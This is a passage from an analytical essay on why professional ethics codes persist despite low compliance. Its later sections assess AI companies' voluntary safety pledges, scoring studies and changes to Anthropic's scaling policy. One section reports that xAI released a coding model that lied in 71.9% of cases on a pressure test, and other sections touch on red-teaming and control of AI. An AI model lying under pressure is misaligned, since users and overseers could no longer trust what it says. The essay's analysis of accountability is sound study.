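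But asking about other people is also biased, because one offender can have many witnesses. *Who Believes in the Storybook Image of the Scientist?* cites a meta-analysis by Daniele Fanelli in which more than 14% of scientists said they had witnessed serious misconduct by their peers, while about 2% admitted fabricating or falsifying data themselves. Some of those who didn't admit it were probably lying, but both figures could be right if each offender had seven colleagues who knew.

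There is also some direct evidence that researchers judge their colleagues too harshly. In *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* (2023), social scientists underestimated how many people in their field posted data or code online. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because it compares their estimates of how many colleagues do this with the share who had ever done it.

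Whichever answers are right, these beliefs help to explain both why the norms survive and why people break them. Scientists who think they follow a rule that most others break have no reason to want it abolished, but they may break it when following it starts to hurt them. Anderson and her co-authors suggest that people copy their peers if they fear a competitive disadvantage. Scientists in competitive fields did report behaviour further from the norms, as did scientists at for-profit firms compared with academics. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (2024) cites another study in which researchers were more willing to use a questionable practice if they thought their profession considered it appropriate.

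This explanation partly fits doctors. Nearly all of them endorse the duty to report unfit colleagues, but the surveys don't show how often they think other doctors report. The explanation doesn't fit California's lawyers well. Many of them disliked the "snitch" rule before it was adopted, but the state's Supreme Court had the power to impose it anyway, so a rule can evidently survive even when the people it binds don't much believe in it.

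### What a code does for a profession

A code may also survive because the profession needs one. The sociologist Andrew Abbott compared professions in 1983 and found that they all have ethics codes, that enforcement depends on how visible a breach is, and that the codes address individuals and emphasize obligations to colleagues. He also found that ethics is associated with a member's status within the profession. Scholars had explained codes either by their benefits to society or by the monopoly they help a profession keep. Abbott added that a profession's ethics is directly tied to its status.

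Most of these properties appear in the professional cases. Percival's advice to protect colleagues' reputations and the clause against criticising other engineers, which came up in the BART case, are obligations to colleagues. The NSPE's code addresses individual engineers, not companies such as Morton Thiokol. The link with status may explain part of the gap in reporting between doctors in universities or hospitals and those in small practices.

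Self-interest clearly explains some clauses. The NSPE's code used to forbid engineers to bid against one another on price, and the society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that the ban broke antitrust law. Self-interest is a harder explanation for a duty to report colleagues, because each report embarrasses the profession. The duty could still benefit the profession if it persuades legislators to leave discipline to the profession, a bargain the AMA's ethics council described in 1991. But then we would expect professions to hide how badly they keep the rule, whereas the AMA's own newspaper reported the survey results in 2007 and 2010.

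In *Honor Among Thieves*, Sanders contrasts the usual view that codes secure what professionals owe to clients and the public with the view that codes are conventions that secure professionals' own interests. The two needn't conflict, because if Davis is right that a code makes it less risky for engineers to refuse dangerous work, the code serves both engineers and the public.

### Rules that organisations keep for show

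Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations decouple formal rules from practice because adopting the rules outsiders expect brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, while following them to the letter might get in the way of the work. On this account, a rule can last indefinitely without anyone following it, because the organisation gets these benefits once outsiders see that the rule exists.

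The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson took this further in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). An organisation often faces conflicting demands, such as safety and speed, and it can satisfy one group with talk and another with action. Talking about safety then makes unsafe action easier, because the talk has calmed the people who would have objected. If Brunsson is right, a code can do harm, since the profession might have faced more pressure to change without it.

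Where there is decoupling, we would expect the organisation to avoid checking whether anyone follows the rule. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which endorses CONSORT without enforcing it, comes closest to this. The evidence from Illinois is more mixed, because the state protects individual lawyers by keeping their unpaid hours confidential, but its regulator publishes totals that make the profession look bad.

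Decoupling doesn't describe most trial sponsors, since many of those who missed the deadline seem to have been trying to meet it. It therefore seems to describe some organisations well, but not whole professions.

### How professing a standard ties people to it

The philosopher Jon Elster draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Brunsson. In his chapter *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (1998), he describes "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Politicians who speak in public can't say that a measure suits them, so they give principled reasons, whether or not they believe them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity, speakers look opportunistic if they use a principle when it helps them and drop it when it doesn't. They may therefore keep to it for the sake of appearances, and some may come to believe it.

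Elster thinks a few impartial people can lead many others to imitate them out of self-interest, particularly when nobody knows who the impartial people are. But somebody has to care about the principle, or nobody would gain by pretending to care about it.

Matthew Jeffers and Alexander Schaefer, in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* (2025), offer a model of why people condemn hypocrites at all. A vegan organisation wants to hire a committed vegan. Any applicant can claim to be one, and if the claim costs nothing, everybody makes it and the employer learns nothing. Condemning hypocrites puts a cost on the false claim alone. In a simplified version of the model, suppose that a false claim gains the applicant *b*, that the chance of exposure is *q*, and that exposure costs *c*. Lying pays only if

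*b* > *q* × *c*.

With a 1 in 20 chance of exposure, the penalty has to be at least 20 times the gain before lying stops paying.

Doctors who endorse the duty to report and then stay silent run very little risk of exposure. Sincere and insincere doctors will therefore give the same answer in a survey, so the 96% agreement in the first American survey is weaker evidence of sincere support than it seems. For overdue trials, the register makes *q* close to 1, but *c* has so far been small.

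Some evidence also goes against Elster. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites research by Daniel Naurin, who found that industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to their own interests more in public than in private. Nina Eliasoph found something similar among activists. Elster had raised another difficulty in *The Market and the Forum* (1986). There are usually several ways to promote the common good, and a group can sincerely come to prefer the one that benefits it most. The engineers who thought that price competition endangered the public may have formed their view this way.

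A public commitment can also make it harder to correct a mistake. In *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, Damele describes how Amintore Fanfani, a Christian Democrat who helped write Italy's postwar constitution, backed a motion against putting general programmes into the text. In a closed commission, he then partly came to agree with his communist opponent. Damele thinks this would have been very difficult in the public assembly.

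The professional cases give Elster limited support. Most of the journal editors whom the COMPare team challenged felt obliged to give reasons, but the *New England Journal* avoided the charge of inconsistency by denying that it had made the commitment. The constraint works best when the promise is specific and someone checks whether it is kept.

### People who keep using the text

The simplest explanation, which fits most of the cases, is that a written standard survives because some people find it useful, even if they aren't the people who are supposed to follow it. Disciplinary bodies quote it in charges, and the Illinois Supreme Court used a long-neglected rule to suspend James Himmel. Teachers put it in courses and exams, so every new generation learns it. Dissenters use it to defend themselves, as the BART engineers did, and campaigners use it to embarrass those who fall short. None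 of these uses depends on high compliance, and a scandal gives all of these people more reason to cite the rule.

This is also why it matters so much that the standard is written down. If it were an unwritten custom that most people ignored, critics would have nothing to cite.

Human rights treaties are a similar case on a larger scale. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui studied government repression from 1976 to 1999. Governments that ratified more human rights treaties did not generally treat their citizens better afterwards, and some treated them worse. Many had signed for show. But repression was lower where citizens had more ties to international non-governmental organisations. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises", because the treaties did little directly but helped to make human rights a standard that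 activists could hold governments to.

The Soviet Union's experience shows how this can happen. In 1975 it signed the Helsinki Final Act, mainly because it wanted other countries to accept Europe's postwar borders. The act wasn't legally binding, but it included promises to respect human rights. The next year the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to document how their government was breaking those promises. The authorities arrested Orlov in 1977 and sent him to a labour camp, but similar groups formed in other Soviet republics and abroad.

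The statistical evidence is less clear than the story. Countries whose citizens can join international organisations are usually freer to begin with, so the organisations may not have caused the better treatment. *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) raises a different problem. The yearly reports that researchers use to score governments had become stricter, because monitors looked harder and counted more kinds of abuse, so a government that behaved the same way could get a worse score each decade. After Fariss corrected for this, countries that had ratified the treaty against torture had better records, not worse ones, which suggests their promises may have meant more than the uncorrected scores implied.

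### Whether codes change what people do

A standard can survive without doing much good. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies of whether company codes affect behaviour. Of these, 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could make things worse.

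Counting studies this way tends to understate a small effect, because small studies, such as the ACM experiment, often miss it. The studies also measured different things. Some compared companies with and without codes, and others asked employees whether they thought a code worked. So the review is better evidence that the effect of codes varies than that codes have no effect.

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined the results of 136 studies of unethical choices at work. Having a code had no detectable effect after accounting for other features of the workplace, but enforcing the code went with substantially fewer unethical choices. This suggests that publishing a code is not enough, though it doesn't prove that enforcement caused the difference, since companies that enforce their codes probably also hire and promote more carefully.

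California is a partial exception, because lawyers' complaints about one another rose sharply there before any well-known punishment under the new reporting rule. Perhaps a new rule has an effect that an old one lacks, because people notice it and expect enforcement.

The idea that people only need reminding of their standards at the right moment was popular in psychology for about a decade, but the two best-known studies behind it have not held up.

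Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely (2008) asked students to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school. The students then solved number puzzles for money and reported their own scores. Among those who could cheat, students who had recalled the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who had recalled books. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) organised a replication in 25 laboratories. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, those who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more puzzles. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, excludes anything close to the original effect.

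In the second study, published in 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues, including Mazar and Ariely, reported that people were more honest on a form when they signed a declaration of honesty at the top, before filling it in, rather than at the bottom. Their most striking evidence came from a car insurer, whose customers seemingly declared about 10% more miles when they signed first. In 2020 the same researchers and two others published new experiments in which the position of the signature made no difference. The following year the blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

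The retraction leaves open whether a pledge is better than no pledge, because both groups of customers had signed one. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the US, who played a game in which they could evade tax. Ten oaths raised honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant effect. So the wording of a promise matters, though a game played once online is weak evidence of whether doctors will report a friend when their code requires it.

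### How publicity can spread a breach

Publishing how often a standard is broken, even to improve compliance, can lead more people to break it. The psychologist Robert Cialdini's best-known example is Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors steal pieces of fossilised wood. One of the park's signs read "Your heritage is being vandalized every day", as quoted on a University of Helsinki blog, and gave the losses as 14 tons a year. New visitors learned from the sign that stealing was wrong, but also that many people did it.

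*Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment that tested different signs by counting how many secretly marked pieces of wood disappeared from along the park's paths. *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (Cialdini, 2003), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that 7.92% of the pieces disappeared when a sign stated that many past visitors had taken wood, and 1.67% when the sign was simply a request not to take any. *Yes!*, a popular book that Cialdini later wrote with two colleagues, gives a rate of 2.92% with no sign.

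These percentages may rest on small numbers, since they match 19, 4 and 7 thefts out of 240 pieces each. On those counts, the rise from 7 to 19 is unlikely to be chance, but the drop from 7 to 4 easily could be. A single visitor who took several pieces could also have changed the results. The experiment is decent evidence that publicizing theft encourages it, but weak evidence that asking people not to steal helps.

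Cialdini concludes that campaigners should stress what people disapprove of and avoid presenting a problem as regrettably common. The park's sign had strengthened the descriptive norm that undercut its injunctive one. A headline saying that a third of doctors stay silent about unfit colleagues could do the same. Campaigners could instead use the same survey to report that two-thirds of doctors speak up.

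That isn't possible where most people break the rule, as with the deadline for trial results, and hiding the compliance rate would be dishonest. The public tracker partly addresses this by naming individual sponsors. A university named on the list learns that others are late too, but also that somebody disapproves and is watching. Punctuality did not improve in the tracker's early years, so nobody can say which message had more effect.

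### When a standard is dead

When people stop making excuses for breaking a standard, they have probably abandoned it, because anyone who offers an excuse accepts that breaking the standard needs one. Low compliance alone doesn't show this, since a standard can survive for decades while most people break it.

The International Court of Justice used this reasoning in 1986, when it ruled on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. States often use force despite the rule against it, but they usually claim self-defence or some other exception. The court held that a state which claims an exception helps "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", even if the exception does not justify what it did.

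Lawyers' old ban on advertising shows what happens when a standard dies. In 1976 two Arizona lawyers, John Bates and Van O'Steen, broke the ban with a newspaper advertisement for cheap legal services, and the state bar disciplined them. The US Supreme Court ruled the next year that states couldn't forbid truthful advertising of this kind. American lawyers now advertise on billboards and buses without explaining themselves, because nobody asks them to.

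By this test, doctors' duty to report unfit colleagues survives. Doctors who stayed silent told researchers that someone else was dealing with the problem or that nothing would have happened if they had reported it. Lawyers' goal of 50 unpaid hours is harder to judge, because people don't owe an excuse for missing a goal. Still, many Illinois lawyers who did none told their regulator that their employers didn't allow it, though they may have given that reason only because the registration form offered it.

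Excuses can also become so routine that they are no longer much evidence that people respect the rule, as NASA's launch waivers did before the Challenger disaster. It therefore matters whether anyone ever rejects one. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected Himmel's excuse, but the FDA has not yet fined a trial sponsor whose excuse was inadequate.

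## AI companies' pledges to governments, and attempts to score them

AI companies made pledges to the US government in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, but nobody got the job of hearing complaints about the companies, the way licensing boards hear patients' complaints about doctors and disciplinary agencies hear clients' complaints about lawyers. Academics and campaigners have tried to make up for this by scoring the companies.

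### What the companies promised the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The document contains eight commitments, and some are much easier to check than others.

| What the companies promised | Can an outsider check it? |
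|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers (red-teaming) | Only if the company describes the tests |
| Share information about risks with governments and one another | Outsiders can see who joins a forum, but not what members share |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Only if the company describes its security |
| Reward people who report flaws | Mostly, because people have to know about a reward to claim it |
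| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Yes, by testing the output |
| Publish a report on each significant new model | Yes |
| Give priority to research on harms to society | Hardly, because the text doesn't say how much is enough |
| Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Hardly, because almost any project would count |

(Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.)

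The promise to publish reports is the easiest to check, but the July 2023 text limits it to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" refers to the day of release, a company that never releases the most powerful model never has to publish a report. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the September version instead compares each new model with the company's own best one.

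The commitments also don't specify what a company should do if its tests go badly. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien note that nothing in them links red-teaming results to the decision to release a model. The preamble says companies have a duty to make sure their products are safe, but a company that found its model dangerous, said so in a report and released the model anyway would have broken none of the eight commitments.

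### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a score for each of the 16 companies:

1. They split the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. The promise to reward people who report flaws, for example, became two questions: has the company set up bounties or prizes, and does its existing bounty programme cover its AI systems?
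2. They collected what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.
3. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it met the indicator, and 0 if they didn't.
4. All four discussed the disagreements and agreed on a final score.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. If each had given a 1 at random half the time, they would have agreed on about 50%, so the commitments evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

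OpenAI came top with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%. (Different versions of the abstract give 52%, 53% and 54%, but the results section gives 53.3%.)

These percentages aren't compliance rates, because a 0 can mean either that a company's documents fell short or that the scorers found none. The companies promised to publish reports, but they never promised to show the public how they were keeping their other pledges.

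Apple is a good example. It met 4 indicators. On 12 others it had published something that Wang and colleagues judged insufficient, such as a description of red-teaming that didn't mention which risks the testers looked for. On the remaining 14 they found no evidence. Apple's score was therefore

4 / 30 ≈ 13%.

Three of the 14 silences concern things that belong in the public reports, such as uses for which a model is unsuitable. There, silence is itself a failure. If the other 11 count as unknown, Apple met

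4 / (30 − 11) ≈ 21%

of the indicators on which there is evidence. Its true score could be anything from 4/30 to 15/30, or 13% to 50%. Even 50% would leave Apple well behind Amazon and Meta, which scored 67%, so the finding that it trails the leading developers survives. But it may not deserve last place, since Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI scored only 37%.

Missing records make doctors look more compliant than they are. Here they probably do the opposite, by hiding some compliance.

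Some companies' scores are also inflated, because Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default for promises that didn't apply. Palantir, which mainly sells software that runs on other companies' models, has 14 of 30 points (47%) in the detailed tables. Seven of those points are for protecting the weights of frontier models, which it doesn't develop, and for labelling audio and images, which its models don't produce. It met 7 of the other 23 indicators (30%).

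Palantir's default points also affect the study's most alarming figure, an average score of 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 companies on zero. The 17% counts Palantir as zero, and including its default points raises the average to 23%. Either way, the score partly measures secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to meet two of the three indicators, so complete silence isn't necessary.

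The 34% average for rewarding people who report flaws is probably stronger evidence of broken promises, because a company gains little by hiding a reward. But some companies invite only selected researchers to take part. Anthropic earned a point for such a programme. Cohere also had one, but disclosed too little about it to earn a point.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the gap. They suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the pledge itself may have changed little. Inflection's score supports this explanation. It signed in July but scored 37%, like many of the later signatories. The other six July companies, all members of an industry body called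 the Frontier Model Forum, scored 67% or more. Membership earned points for sharing information, but only two of the 30 points.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 included much of what the White House text lacked. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to follow it. The framework would set the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and the steps the company would take if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

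Anyone can check whether and when a company published a framework. Checking whether the company follows it is harder, because companies may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They are still supposed to share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments.

The text also has a large escape clause. The companies' approaches, including how they set thresholds and when they stop, "may evolve" as long as the companies explain the changes publicly. A company could therefore drop its promise to stop and still argue that it had kept the Seoul commitments.

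In February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories had not kept every part of the promise (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). That test is strict, because a company fails if it misses a single part. A simpler test is whether a company has published a framework. According to METR's list, ten of the original 16 had done so by December 2025. Of the four companies that MLex (2025) reported had joined just before the Paris summit, Nvidia and Magic had published one, but MiniMax and 01.ai had not. The total was therefore 12 of 20, or 60%, ten months after the deadline. That is close to the 64% of clinical trials due to report results on the American register that had done so, on time or late, in 2019.

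### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, missed the deadline for a finished framework and then released a model that failed one of its tests. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February, contained thresholds such as "X%", with a possible figure in brackets. The draft covered only future models, and xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it released its Grok 4 model without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. (xAI never signed the White House commitments, but the Seoul text also includes a promise to report publicly on models' capabilities and limitations.)

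The full framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August finally included numbers. One set an undemanding limit on lying, as measured by MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. According to Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time.

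xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, gave that model's rate of lying as 71.9%. xAI released it anyway. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes two reasons from the model card. The model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas that could help people do serious harm. It was also meant for coding, and xAI didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

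These reasons have some merit, because a false statement about history matters less in a coding tool than in a chatbot. But xAI used the test to judge the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher replies that this risk is arguably greater when a model acts on its own, as coding agents do. If coding models deserved an exemption, xAI could have written one into the framework a week earlier.

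xAI did at least offer an excuse, which suggests that it still thought a breach of the threshold needed one. However, nobody had the authority to reject the excuse, as the Illinois Supreme Court did with Himmel's. The framework's "may utilize" wording also makes it hard to say that xAI broke a duty.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. If the test had 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so a score of 49% would be hard to distinguish from a narrow failure. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) used a modified version of the test, which makes newer scores hard to compare with the old limit. The company replaced the framework in December 2025 with one that xAI (2025) says complies with a new California law, and xAI (2026) published another version in June 2026.

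### Whether Google tested Deep Think again

The Midas Project has also accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required, which OpenAI disputes. The group's complaint about Google is harder to judge because it and Google disagree about what Google released.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, Google published no new evaluations for this update.

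When asked about this, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Questioned further, the spokesperson said that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these showed the launch was safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

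Even if Google's first answer is true, it doesn't settle whether the promise was kept. The promise depends on how much performance improves, and a mode that lets an old model run longer before answering can improve it a great deal. A score that more than doubles looks like a material increase, although solving abstract puzzles is very different from designing a weapon.

The second answer is a better defence, because testing a model and publishing the results are separate steps. If Google ran suitable new tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate. Outsiders haven't seen the tests, so they can't tell whether Google broke its framework or was only slow to publish.

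### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) measures, among other things, whether companies keep their promises. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

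| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

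The companies scored worst on their plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten human survival, where none got more than a D+. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Mistral both signed the Seoul commitments. According to the index, Z.ai still has no published framework more than a year after the deadline. Its recommendation for Mistral is to publish a full one.

Some of the reviewers were known critics of the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that panel members such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger share its concerns. Reviewers who think the whole industry is reckless will probably give every company low grades, so a C+ means little on its own. Their views should distort the ranking less. Wang and colleagues used a very different method and ranked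 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the same order, except that OpenAI and Anthropic were swapped. But both studies give companies higher scores for disclosing more, so some agreement was to be expected.

The choice of indicators is also a problem. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and the five companies that did took the top five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, but answering also fills gaps in the evidence. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute itself organised, so a company that has kept all its promises can still lose credit for disagreeing with the institute.

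Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, but this edition added two indicators, one on military use and one on how companies respond to serious incidents. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much one harsh reviewer lowered an average.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, because their customers can build in the safety controls they need. It added that outsiders can scrutinise open models, whereas a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as the one on stopping users from retraining a model to remove its safeguards. But it doesn't explain why Mistral lacks a full safety framework, since Meta has published one and has also released the weights of some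 of its most advanced models.

The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach danger thresholds. Some made pausing depend on what competitors do. The reviewers wrote that such changes have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Whatever readers think of the reviewers' views, they can check this finding by comparing the old and new texts. Under Seoul's escape clause, though, a company that publicly explains such a change may not have broken its word.

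In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if other well-resourced companies, including ones in the US and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. They didn't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide. On this account the companies resemble Bicchieri's conditional followers, who obey a rule if they believe enough others will. The companies may be sincere, but one that never intended to pause could safely make the same pledge as long as no such agreement existed.

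## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its replacement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from any AI company. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready, regardless of what its competitors did. The company withdrew that promise in February 2026. The latest version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what competitors are doing.

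### The promise in 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level paired dangerous capabilities with the safeguards required for them. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then need security strong enough to keep criminal hackers from stealing the model's weights. It also couldn't release the model until expert red-teamers had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

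The pause followed from a testing schedule:

1. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and every three months.
2. The tests would give a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that just missed triggering one test would therefore be at most 4/6 of the way to that level by the next.
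3. If a test gave a warning and the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

Anthropic expected the main requirements of its policy to be "difficult, binding constraints". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement for the British government, called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy, which the company said it was adopting unilaterally. But when Anthropic announced the policy, it described the commitments as its "current best guess". The board could change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that receives reports on the company's safety decisions.

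The promise had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic said it might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible. In a footnote, Anthropic added that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

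### How the promise weakened before 2026

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) widened the escape clause, which no longer required the involvement of a rogue state. The clause now applied if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

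This is close to the excuse the 2023 footnote ruled out. Anthropic put the change in another footnote, and the changelog for the second version lists eleven notable changes but not this one.

The promise to pause also became narrower. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed Anthropic to use interim measures if they gave the same assurance as the full safeguards. The company would pause training only if security fell short, not if the safeguards for releasing a model were late. The policy no longer included the promise to plan the company's finances for a pause. In March 2025, two months before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below.

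Some of these changes followed breaches. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few small failures, which are still listed on its website (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk, and responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but a company that relaxes a rule after breaking it will look more compliant the next year without behaving any differently.

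### What became of each promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4, which keeps the structure of 3.0.

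| Promise in May 2025 | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|
| Use ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Kept it as a company plan, but only for chemical and biological weapons |
| Use stronger safeguards, probably ASL-4, for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes | Moved the stronger safeguards to the industry recommendations; plans to apply ASL-3 protections to more uses |
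| Protect models that could dramatically speed up AI research from theft by states | Moved it to the industry recommendations; plans research projects on extreme security |
| Argue in writing that the risk from models with unintended goals is acceptable, once a model can replace a junior researcher | Replaced it with regular Risk Reports |
| Pause training if ASL-3 security isn't ready | Made delays conditional on competitors, and only for far more capable models |
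| Withdraw a model or delete its weights if nothing else reduces the risk enough | Dropped it |
| Tell the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 safeguards | Dropped it from the policy |
| Commission a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures | Kept it |

(Anthropic covers its legal obligations in a separate compliance document.)

The new promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will delay such a model in two situations:

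- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained those risks. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Under the new rule, Anthropic does not promise to delay if even one competitor is close behind and careless. The old escape clause covered roughly the same case, so the written rules differ less than they first seem to. They differ more when nobody knows how careful the competitors are. The old rule required Anthropic to pause unless it could point to a reckless competitor, while the new one lets it continue unless it has good evidence that its competitors are far behind or safe.

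The burden of proof has therefore shifted, much as it did for Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch. Companies reveal little about their unreleased models, so the evidence will probably be unclear in most cases. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

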